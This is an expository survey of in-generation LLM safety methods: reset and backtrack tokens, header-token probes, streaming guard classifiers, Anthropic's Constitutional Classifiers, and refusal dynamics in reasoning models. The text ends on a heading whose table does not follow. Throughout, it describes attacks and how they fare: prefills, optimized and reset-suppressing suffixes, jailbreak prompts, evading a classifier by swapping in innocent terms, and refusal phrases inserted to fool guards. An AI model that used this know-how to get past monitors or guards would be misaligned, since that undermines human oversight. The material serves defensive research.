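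The software deletes the withdrawn text only from the copy that the user receives, so the text stays in the model's context. Zhang and colleagues think this can help the model write a safer replacement. It also makes the method easy to train, because a reply with one reset is still a single sequence of tokens and the usual training methods work on it. Earlier researchers had tried a backspace token that removes one preceding token and can occur any number of times, which does not fit easily with methods such as RLHF.

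Other kinds of model can remove text from the context itself. A diffusion language model fills in masked positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a system that checks the first block of text and, if it looks unsafe, masks its tokens again and has the model refill them.

### Teaching the model when to reset

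The team started from the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B because the chat versions had already had heavy safety training. They used 1,367 safety examples, each with a request, a safe reply and a harmful reply, and about nine times as many general examples. They truncated each harmful reply at a random point, repeating until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the fragment harmful. This gave the model harmful text to recognize without teaching it to finish a harmful answer before withdrawing it.

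Supervised fine-tuning minimized the average of

L = −log P(reset, s | x, h₁ … hₖ) − log P(s | x)

The first term teaches the model to reset after a harmful opening and then write the safe reply. As in recovery training, the harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model does not learn to write them. The second term trains the model on the safe reply in the ordinary way.

Supervised training alone did little for safety. On harmful requests, Llama reset in only 0.2% of its replies and Gemma in 2.4%. When the team prefilled a cooperative opening, those rates rose to 66.7% and 56.7%. The models had learned to withdraw an opening that someone else supplied, but they seldom withdrew their own. This may be partly because the harmful openings in the training examples also came from a dataset rather than from the model.

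The team then applied direct preference optimization to two kinds of pair:

- After a harmful opening, the model should prefer a reset and a safe reply to the rest of the harmful answer.
- After a safe opening, it should prefer the rest of the safe reply to a reset and a harmful answer.

The two replies in a pair share an opening o, so the opening drops out of the comparison. If a and b are the two ways of continuing,

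log P(o, a | x) − log P(o, b | x) = log P(a | x, o) − log P(b | x, o)

Preference training acts directly on the choice between resetting and continuing the answer, whereas supervised training never compares the two. After preference training, Llama reset in 49.9% of replies to harmful requests and Gemma in 60.6%.

In these pairs, the preferred reply always ends safely and the rejected one always ends in harm, so the model cannot learn from them that replacing one safe reply with another is wasteful. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair that would address this, but they did not try it.

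### Fewer harmful replies

The main test used 1,033 harmful prompts from four public sets. The comparison models had the same training data and the same two training stages, but no reset token. With the token, the share of harmful replies fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma. (The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting figure as 6.1%, apparently by mistake.) Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10, rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training examples and judged the replies, so the models may have learned partly to produce replies that this classifier rates as safe. A different judge might find a smaller gain.

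The advantage grew when the team sampled replies at a temperature of 1 instead of generating them greedily. Llama's rate of harmful replies rose to 14.4% without the reset token, but only to 2.8% with it. When the team drew ten replies to each prompt, the ordinary Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 66% of the prompts, compared with 16% for the Llama with resets. For Gemma, the share was more than 80% without resets and 39% with them.

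If every prompt carried the same 2.8% risk, ten draws would produce at least one harmful reply for about 25% of prompts (1 − 0.972¹⁰). The measured 16% is lower because the failures cluster on certain prompts, but a user who tries ten times could still get a harmful answer to about one request in six.

### Attacks, including one aimed at the token

The team also tested four attacks, assuming that users cannot type the reset token or change its probability. The table gives the results for Llama after both stages of training.

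| Attack on Llama-3-8B | Success without reset token | Success with reset token | Replies with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative prefill | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Optimized suffix | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Suffix optimized to suppress resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| Long jailbreak prompts refined by a search | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

A cooperative opening led the ordinary model to comply, but it made the retrained model almost certain to reset. If the commitment point depends on what the user finally receives, such an opening nearly commits the retrained model to a safe reply.

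The attack in the third row searches for a suffix that makes the harmful answer likely and a reset unlikely at every position. It succeeded 21.0% of the time against Llama and 27.5% against Gemma, about the same as the ordinary suffix attack, despite using roughly four times the computation. This is encouraging, but resets do not account for all of the attack's failures. Llama did not reset in 63.5% of these replies, and the attack succeeded in only 21.0%, so at least 42.5% of replies were safe without a reset. The search may have had trouble finding suffixes that met both aims.

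The long jailbreak prompts worked better, although nobody had designed them to defeat the reset token. They succeeded 37.0% of the time against Llama and 60.0% against Gemma. Llama failed to reset in only 15.5% of cases, so in at least 21.5% it reset and then gave a harmful answer anyway. The reset discards the start of the model's answer but leaves the attacker's prompt in place, so the model has to answer the same prompt again.

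Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider could prevent this kind of failure by ignoring whatever follows a reset and returning a standard refusal. The token would then serve only as an alarm. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained models to use a token this way. The model inserts the token into harmful text but otherwise writes as before, and the provider decides what to do. The provider can also monitor the token's probability and act before the model produces it. For two of the three models tested, a probability of 0.1% was enough to count as an alarm.

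### The cost of taking words back

Every reset wastes the tokens generated before it. On the harmful prompts, resets added about one second to the average wait for the first word of the final answer and cut useful output per second by about 12%. On ordinary prompts, resets were rare and had almost no effect on output.

Many of the resets were false alarms. Llama reset in about 515 of the 1,033 replies, but the comparison model gave harmful answers to only about 54 of the prompts. In one case, the model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and declined again at greater length. Some of the other resets may have discarded harmful openings that the comparison model would not have written, since a model that can discard a harmful opening has less need to avoid writing one.

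A provider can make resets rarer by subtracting a fixed amount from the reset token's score at each step. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of a reset by e⁵, or about 148. A reset probability of 99.9% would fall to 87%, and one of 50% would fall below 1%. In the team's tests, subtracting 5 removed most of the delay and left safety about the same. Subtracting 20 doubled the rate of harmful replies to around 3%, still below the ordinary model's 5.2%. Either some resets still happened with that penalty, or the training had also made the model safer in ways that do not depend on resetting.

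These measurements leave out a problem with streaming, in which a chat service shows each word as the model produces it. A user may read or copy harmful text before the service withdraws it. Because a reset can come at any point, the service can fully prevent this only by holding back the whole reply until it is finished, which makes the user wait much longer than a second.

As a compromise, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, hid only the latest 40 tokens from the user while a separate guard model checked the text. When the guard found harm, the system deleted those 40 tokens, returned the model to its earlier state and had it write a replacement. Users waited an average of 57 tokens, 40 of them at the start of the reply. The system cannot take back harmful text that the guard detects more than 40 tokens after the model wrote it.

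*SafeRI* (2026) trains image-and-text models to change course just before the first clearly risky token, to avoid showing the user harmful text and then withdrawing it. But the system has to recognize the danger before there is any harmful text to judge. With an agent, withdrawal may not be possible, because deleting a command from the transcript does not undo its effects.

### Editing only the offending passage

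A reset is wasteful when a long answer contains one bad sentence. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of correct code and then adds an offensive comment. The paper's method, from Google and Virginia Tech, corrects only the comment. The model produces a backtrack token and repeats the offending passage word for word to identify what to remove. It then produces a replace token, writes a safe version and carries on.

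Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, such as one pair for toxicity and another for bias. A provider can then adjust one policy without affecting the others. A medical researcher might need a model that does not withdraw medical information.

For training data, the team had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write 128,000 questions with answers that turned harmful at some point, along with safe replacements. As with the reset token, the training loss excluded the original harmful passages. In a test with 100 prefilled replies that began helpfully and then turned toxic, Gemma 2 9B continued the harm in 52% of cases before this training and 9% after.

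The paper also reports 45% for "resetting", but this is not a fair test of the reset token. The comparison used Qi and colleagues' recovery training, which has no reset token, and it lacked the preference training that made resets common. The test replies also followed the same pattern as BSAFE's training data.

BSAFE's tokens can also protect a model during later fine-tuning. Wherever the original model gives the backtrack tokens a combined probability above 1%, the method trains the new model to keep those probabilities instead of learning the next word of the new data. The team fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples and then attacked it with prefills from HEx-PHI. The attack succeeded 7.7% of the time with this protection and 80.3% with Qi and colleagues' constraint, which protects the first few tokens. Without a prefill, the rates were 3.3% and 5.3%, so protecting the first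 few tokens usually kept the model from starting a harmful answer but did little to help it stop one already begun.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) tried to fix two weaknesses of BSAFE in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*. Repeating the harmful passage took time, and the artificial training data lowered the quality of ordinary answers. In a direct comparison, a model trained on BSAFE's data won 28.2% of the time and a standard model won 71.8%. Mathematics tests had not revealed the difference.

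The new method, RLBF, replaces the repetition with two tokens, one for the type of violation and one for the number of tokens to delete. The software removes that many tokens from the user's copy, and the model continues from there. This saved an average of 72.6 tokens per corrected reply, or about three seconds on a hosted model. As with a reset, the deleted text remains in the model's context, so a later sentence could refer to something the user can no longer see.

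The team made training examples by inserting harmful passages that fitted the context into the model's own good answers, so they knew exactly how much to delete and how each answer should continue. The model trained on this data won 49.4% of comparisons with the standard model, so the loss of quality had almost disappeared.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote its own answers and a second language model, the critic, scored them.

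| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without backtracking | +1.0 |
| Wrote a harmful answer without backtracking | −1.0 |
| Withdrew a harmful passage and continued well | +1.0 |
| Withdrew a harmful passage and continued badly | −0.2 |
| Withdrew a harmless passage | −0.5 |

Unlike the preference pairs for the reset token, this scheme penalizes needless withdrawals. Suppose a passage has a probability q of being harmful, the rest of the answer is safe, and any replacement would be good. Withdrawing the passage earns an average reward of q − 0.5(1 − q), and leaving it earns (1 − q) − q. Withdrawing earns more when q is above about 0.43, so the model should learn to withdraw even some passages that are slightly more likely to be safe than harmful. However, the model receives no penalty for a harmful passage that it successfully withdraws, so the scheme gives it little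 direct encouragement to avoid writing one in the first place.

The team tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. The table shows the range of their attack success rates for plain harmful requests and for replies with harmful text inserted in the middle.

| Training | Harmful text inserted | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat training | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 61–72% | 22–25% |
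| Circuit breakers | 13–18% | 17–21% |
| Supervised backtracking | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| RLBF | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Supervised training on examples of withdrawal was enough to make the model withdraw harmful text inserted into its reply, but the model needed reinforcement learning to withdraw harmful text it had written itself. Zhang and colleagues' models also reset often after a prefill, but rarely did so in their own replies until they had preference training. In RLBF, reinforcement learning used text the model had written. The critic did not need to be especially accurate, since attack success rates on plain requests were still only 2% to 4% with a critic that was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%.

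When the team blocked the backtrack tokens in one RLBF model, the success rate on plain harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%. The model's safety therefore depended heavily on withdrawing harmful text, as one would expect from the rewards. It evidently still began harmful answers to about one in six of these requests. The team uses a small buffer to hide such passages from the user, but the user would see part of any passage longer than the buffer before the model withdrew it.

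RLBF also did well against optimized suffixes, which succeeded 4.7% of the time on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI. Those rates did not change when the attack also tried to suppress the backtrack tokens. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the team may have taken the baseline from an earlier paper. The reported rates without RLBF, 65.6% and 36.5%, are the exact figures Qi and colleagues had published for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is not one of the five models.

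### Use by AI companies

There is no clear public evidence that any laboratory uses reset or backtrack tokens in a released model. Researchers at Meta and Google developed the methods, but their papers report experiments on open models rather than products. Companies publish few details of their safety training, so some may use the tokens without reporting it. The closest case is at Alibaba, whose Qwen team developed CARE's method of rolling back text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's guard model, which checks replies token by token, and tests it with that method. The guard, rather than the model writing the reply, signals when to withdraw text.

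Later results give developers some reason to hesitate before using reset training. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the original reset token, applied reset training to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that reasons before it answers. The share of safe replies to harmful requests rose from 57.8% to 84.4%, but ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 96.8%. When harmful text was prefilled in the model's reasoning, the share was 67.5% with resets and 79.2% with reinforcement learning. Resets did better on one set of jailbreak prompts, at 78.5% against 68.9%, and the two methods did about equally well on another. Because the two versions of the model were trained by entirely different methods, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the token.

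## Checking an answer while it is being written

A reset token works only in a model that has learned to produce it. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and check each reply at intervals during generation, using the model itself or a separate classifier.

### A second header in the middle of the reply

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Chicago (not the group behind the reset token) presented Any-Depth Alignment, which uses the model itself to check its answer. Safety-trained models refuse most reliably right after the assistant header. The team found that this remains true when the header is inserted again halfway through a harmful answer. The model then predicts the opening of a new reply instead of the next word of the old one.

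The simpler version of the method has three steps:

1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, reusing the computations already stored for it.
2. It adds the assistant header to the copy and has the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, the user receives the refusal and the reply ends. Otherwise the software discards the copy and the original reply continues.

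This lookahead requires no training or access to activations. Checking every 100 tokens increases the number of tokens the model generates by up to 20%.

The new header gives the model another chance to refuse, and it can now use what it has written so far as evidence. Even if a jailbreak prompt disguises what the user wants, a harmful answer has to contain the harmful material.

### Reading the header tokens directly

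The other version replaces the lookahead with a probe. The software adds the header to the copy, runs the model once and applies the probe to the activations at a single header token, such as the word "assistant" in Llama 3.1's template. If the probe detects harm, the software stops the reply. The team trained a probe for each model on 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, sampling every 25 tokens up to a depth of 500 tokens.

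On held-out conversations, these probes were more than 99.5% accurate across the model families tested. Probes on the last written token did consistently worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the header activations for harmful and harmless replies also moved further apart as the reply grew longer, while those at the last written token became more mixed.

One likely reason is that the activations at a written token vary with the word and with what has to come next in the sentence, while the header token is always the same and training has made it the place where a reply turns towards refusing or answering. Probes on an inserted line break, which is also the same every time, did much worse, so consistency alone is not enough. The team also found that internal features linked to refusal in Gemma 2 were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer and became active at the inserted header.

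### Results at depth

Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests after a 100-token prefill. Re-inserting the header raised that rate to above 95%, and it stayed above that level after 500 tokens. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused, or a check stopped it, after 500 harmful tokens. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless questions that set off a false alarm.

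| Protection for Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | – |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% | – |
| Header with lookahead | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Header with probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Asking the model if its reply was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate guard model | 94.6% | 93.0% | 1.3% |

Gemma's compliance at this depth looks settled, since it almost never refused without protection, but a few template tokens were enough to bring back most refusals.

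The protection from recovery training declined steadily with depth and was easy to undo. Fifty updates of harmless fine-tuning cut the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate under a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. The header probe still detected more than 99% of these prefills after 1,000 updates.

In the open models, the probe stayed near 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, even in a DeepSeek model for which the lookahead worked poorly. That model evidently represented the harm at the new header but often failed to refuse there, which is further evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate.

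The same difference appeared when the team used jailbreak prompts instead of prefills, with a check every 25 tokens. Four attacks on Gemma succeeded 76.5% of the time on average without protection, 19.5% with the lookahead and 2.0% with the probe. For Ministral-8B, which has had less safety training, the figures were 98.0%, 60.0% and 2.0%. The lookahead can recover only a refusal that the model would give at the start of a reply.

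Neither version does much harm to ordinary use. On seven standard tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, the probe wrongly stopped Gemma on at most 1.8% of questions. The probe's false-alarm rate on XSTest excludes the 14.0% of questions that Gemma refused on its own.

Each probe check took about 25 milliseconds, however long the reply was. A guard model of similar size needed nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token reply. This comparison assumes the guard rereads the whole reply at every check, which guards built for streaming don't do.

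### Why the probe may look better than it is

The harmful conversations used to train the probe and the test prefills both came from a GPT model that the team had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. Its answers have a recognizable style and often open by promising an exhaustive guide. The harmless training conversations came from elsewhere, so the probe could have learned partly to recognize this model's writing. The tests for false alarms would not have exposed that.

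The jailbreak results show that style cannot be the whole explanation, because the protected model wrote the harmful text itself in those tests. But these results were less stable than the prefill results. After 500 updates of harmless fine-tuning, one attack got past the probe on Gemma in 50% of cases, up from 2%. The probe still caught nearly all the prefills, so the prefill test seems to be easier.

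The prefills were also openly harmful from an early point, so they provide little evidence about answers that turn harmful gradually. None of the attacks targeted the probe. The probe got credit for raising an alarm, while an untreated model got credit only if it wrote a recognizable refusal phrase within 50 tokens.

The Claude result has a different weakness. Anthropic's service did not let the team insert template tokens, so they added an extra assistant message containing only the word "assistant". That word might have brought back refusals simply by interrupting the text, as one of Kwon's controls did. Adding an unrelated word instead would test this.

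### Classifiers that read along

A separate guard model can check replies without access to the model's activations. Many guards judge only complete replies, which is too late for a streaming service. A streaming guard judges the unfinished text, which is harder. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins by naming the first thing needed to synthesize a compound. That reply could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. The guard risks cutting off an overview if it stops the reply there, and letting a procedure through if it waits.

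Designers handle this trade-off differently. *ADTGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) checks every token before releasing it, while *SentGuard* (2026) waits for complete sentences because single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. Lenin and colleagues' guard scores each token's probability of harm and stops the reply if one token reaches at least 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The higher threshold catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches answers that gradually become harmful.

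Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are the best-documented system of this type at a major AI company. Anthropic generated their training examples from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checked the prompt, and another scored the reply as the model wrote it and stopped generation when the score crossed a threshold. The second classifier did not receive the prompt, so attackers could evade it by having the model replace dangerous terms with innocent ones.

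Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's successor system, which judges the reply together with the prompt. A linear probe on Claude's own activations monitors every conversation during generation. If its score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

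The training labels say only whether a whole exchange is harmful, not where the harm begins. Suppose a harmful and a harmless exchange start with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on those shared words, although they are harmless. The team avoided this by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens and giving the error at each position t a weight

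wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. If the opening of a harmful exchange scores −3 and the harmful passage scores 3, a token in the passage counts about 400 times as much as one in the opening. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on whatever looks most harmful, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

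This probe reads the written tokens and needs no inserted header. On a stored set of about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, it kept the attack success rate to about 1.4%. A probe that combines all the layers and averages over several tokens can therefore get a usable signal from written tokens, at least on the narrow subject of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang and colleagues had compared probes that read one layer at one position.

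In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. The published rate for the first system was 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues list 0.073% for the version they used as a baseline, so the improvement may be smaller than the published rate suggests. The saving in computation is clearer. The first system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23%, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an increase of about 1% for the new one.

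Anthropic also ran a bounty program that paid outsiders to attack the system. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, but no single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found about four serious weaknesses. The difference is encouraging but could be partly luck. Expert attackers outside the program did find such methods against an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

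### What the user receives

Since Claude 4, Anthropic's API, which developers use to access its models, has been able to stop a reply partway. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows that the developer receives the text written so far, followed by the stop reason "refusal" and usually the policy area concerned, such as cybersecurity. When Claude itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text.

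The classifier does not write an apology or a safe alternative for the user. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide *Streaming refusals* stated that developers had to supply their own message. Further requests in the conversation will also be refused unless the developer removes or rewrites the turn that triggered the classifier.

As with a reset, the user may already have read the partial reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard this partial reply, but they still pay for it. If the classifier stops the request before any output, the reply is empty.

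Developers can have another Claude model take over after a refusal. Without streaming, the second model answers from the beginning, without seeing the partial reply. With streaming, it picks up from the text already sent, much like a model given a prefill, except that another Claude model wrote the opening. It therefore has to avoid continuing the reply that the classifier has just stopped.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's filters are Constitutional Classifiers for weapons-related content, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, which acknowledges that they sometimes block legitimate requests. Newer models have classifiers for more subjects. Claude Opus 5.5 has one for biology as well as the cybersecurity classifier, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

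A refusal triggered by a classifier does not show that the model changed course, because the model might have finished answering if the surrounding system had not stopped it.

### Monitoring from output probabilities

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested a monitor that needs neither a second model nor access to activations. At each step it compares the scores the model gives to two lists of words:

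Sₜ = average score of compliance words − average score of refusal words

The compliance list includes "Sure" and "Step 1", and the refusal list includes "Sorry" and "I can't". A negative value means that the model leans towards refusing. Across four open models and three kinds of attack, the value usually turned negative early when an attack failed, and late or never when it succeeded. When one successful and one failed attack were picked at random, the average value over the first five tokens was higher for the successful attack 77% of the time.

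The team turned this into a rule that stops the answer and gives a standard refusal if the value has not become negative within five tokens. The rule cut the average attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. One attack's success rate on Mistral fell from 80% to zero, but attacks that built up over several turns succeeded exactly as often as before in all four models.

The rule caused no false alarms on plain harmless questions, where a model has little reason to lean towards refusal as it starts its answer. When the team wrapped harmless questions in the same formats as the attacks, the rule stopped 46.0% of the replies. Also requiring a sign of harm before the first token reduced this to 12.6%.

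The monitor needs the scores of all the words on its lists, so the 20 most probable tokens are not enough. It would miss a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful answer, because it measures how far the model leans towards refusing, not whether the reply is harmful.

### When a refusal phrase misleads the guard

Guard models can make the same mistake even when they read the whole reply. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (August 2026) added a refusal sentence to harmful replies and left everything else unchanged. For each of nine guards, they counted how often at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

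Starting harmful replies with a complete refusal sentence that included an apology changed 37.7% of the verdicts from WildGuard, a widely used guard. Shorter refusals had less effect, with a two-word fragment changing 4.6% of verdicts. Neutral sentences, such as one naming the capital of France, changed only 0.7%.

The training data is a likely explanation. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "harmless". A guard can do well on such data by treating refusal phrases as proof of safety. Two guards trained on a more varied collection of safe replies were barely more sensitive to refusals than to neutral sentences.

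A refusal sentence at the end of a reply can also mislead a guard model. On a second test set, a sentence placed there misled the smallest Llama Guard 3 model in 39.1% of cases, compared with 8.1% at the start. A late refusal would not affect a streaming guard that had already stopped the reply, but an early one could mislead it before the harmful part arrives. Tian and colleagues' fine-tuned models often refused first and then complied.

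Feng and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining by switching off the attention heads and neurons most responsible for it. These made up at most 8.6% of the total in any guard. Across seven guards, the average share of verdicts changed by an opening refusal fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards remained about as good as before at recognizing genuine refusals.

A guard can also base its verdict on the prompt, before the reply begins. In Lenin and colleagues' first training set, 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well from the prompt alone. They tested this with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, and the guard classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. They then trained it on new examples in which about half of the harmful replies began safely, and averaged the parameters of the old and new versions.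 On six standard tests, the resulting guard raised 38% fewer false alarms, and its average F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed harm, rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100.

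## Reasoning models: refusal decided during the thinking

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace sits between special tokens after the assistant header. Unlike a model that answers directly, a reasoning model could decide whether to refuse before the trace begins, at any sentence in it, or at the transition to the answer.

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for this point in four open models. DeepSeek made two of them by training Llama-3.1-8B and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 samples from its far larger reasoning model, R1. Alibaba used the same method, called distillation, to make the third, Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek documents no separate safety training for its distilled models. By contrast, OpenAI trained the fourth model, gpt-oss-20b, with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about written safety policies.

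### Five traces and 25 answers per prompt

The team collected 1,946 prompts from five public test sets, some clearly harmful and others borderline. For the first experiment they added 500 borderline prompts, because gpt-oss refused most of the original ones. Each model wrote five reasoning traces per prompt and then five answers after each trace. A judge model read the prompt and the answer, but not the trace, and rated the answer:

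score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

The refusal rating is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1. A refusal gets an overall score of 0, and a detailed, persuasive harmful answer gets 1.

If a model had settled the outcome before it began thinking, it would not matter which trace it wrote. The team tested this by comparing two averages, where σ is the standard deviation:

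- Given the prompt alone: (1/n) Σᵢ σ(sᵢ)
- Given the prompt and a trace: (1/n) Σᵢ (1/kᵢ) Σⱼ σ(sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢ contains all the scores for prompt i, sᵢⱼ contains the scores of the answers that follow trace j of that prompt, n is the number of prompts and kᵢ is the number of traces for prompt i. In the team's example, a prompt has two traces, and every answer scores 0 after the first and 1 after the second. The standard deviation is 0 within each trace but 0.5 across the whole prompt, so the outcome depends entirely on which trace the model writes.

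| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, prompt alone | Standard deviation, prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama (8B) | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Distilled Qwen (7B) | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Once gpt-oss has finished thinking, its answers hardly vary. In the distilled models about half of the variation remains, although some of it will come from how detailed the harmful answers are rather than from whether the model refuses.

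Part of the drop occurs because a standard deviation computed from five answers tends to be smaller than one computed from 25, even if the trace has no effect. If a model refused a prompt half the time regardless of its thinking, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.43 with five answers and 0.49 with 25. The relative gap widens when one outcome is rare. This effect could not produce the drop in gpt-oss, but it may account for a fair part of the drop in the other three models.

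The effect of the thinking is clearer in individual prompts. For a request about identity theft, the team sampled ten answers after each of the distilled Llama's five traces. All ten answers after a given trace got the same score, which was 0 for three of the traces and 1 for the other two.

### How many sentences it takes

To find where in the thinking such outcomes form, the team selected prompts like this one, with a standard deviation of at least 0.43 given the prompt alone and at most 0.03 given a trace. They randomly chose 32 of these for the distilled Llama and 32 for gpt-oss. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model finish the thinking and answer ten times from each cut. This is the usual search for a commitment point, done by sentence instead of by token.

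In the distilled Llama, the variation fell sharply near the start of the thinking, and in many traces it nearly vanished after one sentence. In gpt-oss, it shrank gradually over the whole trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the early drop, because a model that learns by imitating traces can learn to produce text that looks like deliberation without using it to decide. The two models also differ in size and safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

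Next, the team prefilled opening sentences from the distilled Llama's own traces and sampled 15 completions from each. For the identity-theft request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to very different scores. Completions averaged 0.98 when the opening raised the question of how someone might commit the crime, but all 15 scored 0.00 when it was a statement that someone was asking how to commit it.

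The distilled Qwen model responded similarly to the same openings, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13. The two models have different bases but the same teacher, R1, so they may have learned these associations from its traces. The team did not test R1 itself.

For other requests, the model usually refused when the opening described what the user was asking for, and often complied when the opening took on the task as the model's own. For a request to build a hoax website, openings of the first kind scored 0.00 in both models, while openings of the second kind scored 0.60 and 0.77 in Llama and 1.00 in Qwen. There were exceptions, such as an opening about trying to help a user spread a false political story, after which both models refused every time.

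Only the supplied sentence differed between these runs, and the model's activations at the end of the prompt are the same whichever trace follows. The wording must therefore have affected the outcome, rather than just reflecting a choice the model had already made. For these prompts, whether the user gets a refusal depends largely on a few randomly sampled words at the start of the thinking.

### A less separable refusal direction

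Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried to switch refusal off by ablating a refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues had done in models that answer directly. They computed one version of the direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from all the thinking tokens. They tested both on 24 prompts that all four models normally refused.

In the distilled Llama, ablating the direction from the thinking was far more effective than ablating the one from the prompt (an average score of 0.89 against 0.29). In the distilled Qwen, it was somewhat less effective (0.71 against 0.82). For gpt-oss, the scores were 0.52 and 0.56, but with the prompt direction ablated, 40% of its traces never finished, and the team counted those as zero. Many of the unfinished traces looped or turned into gibberish.

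Ablation also typically lowered the models' scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning by 5% to 30% of their original values. The prompt and thinking directions were mostly quite different from each other, which suggests that refusal in these models depends on more than one signal.

### The refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about where refusal fails. The team trained a probe on the last layer's activations at the final token before the answer, using harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless requests that it had answered. The probe gave a refusal score between 0 and 1 and was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. The team then applied it at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking.

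In several poorly aligned models, including DeepSeek's distilled Llama and Qwen, the score rose and then levelled off during the thinking, at about the same height as in safer models. It then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, which close the thinking and are the same in every reply. The team calls this fall the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose at the end.

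Because the closing tokens never change, any difference in their activations between one request and another has to reach them from earlier text through attention heads. To find the heads responsible, Yin and colleagues isolated each head's contribution Δh at the cliff and applied the probe's weights W and offset b to it:

s = W · Δh + b

A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. When the team switched off 3% of the heads, the attack success rate fell below 10%. Without the change, it was about 32% for the distilled Llama and 31% for the distilled Qwen on one set of plain harmful requests. Switching off 10% more than doubled the refusal score at the cliff, but the team did not generate replies with that many switched off because the text can collapse.

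This shows that the heads affect refusal, but not that they act only at the cliff, because switching off a head removes its output at every position. Yin and colleagues also warn that the same heads may serve other tasks and that a network can partly compensate for missing components.

They therefore proposed a more practical repair, which uses the cliff to choose training data. If I is the refusal score on the plateau and I′ is the score at the end, each example gets a misalignment score

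MS = I − I′

An example that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7. The team kept the 700 safety examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. The table shows attack success rates after training.

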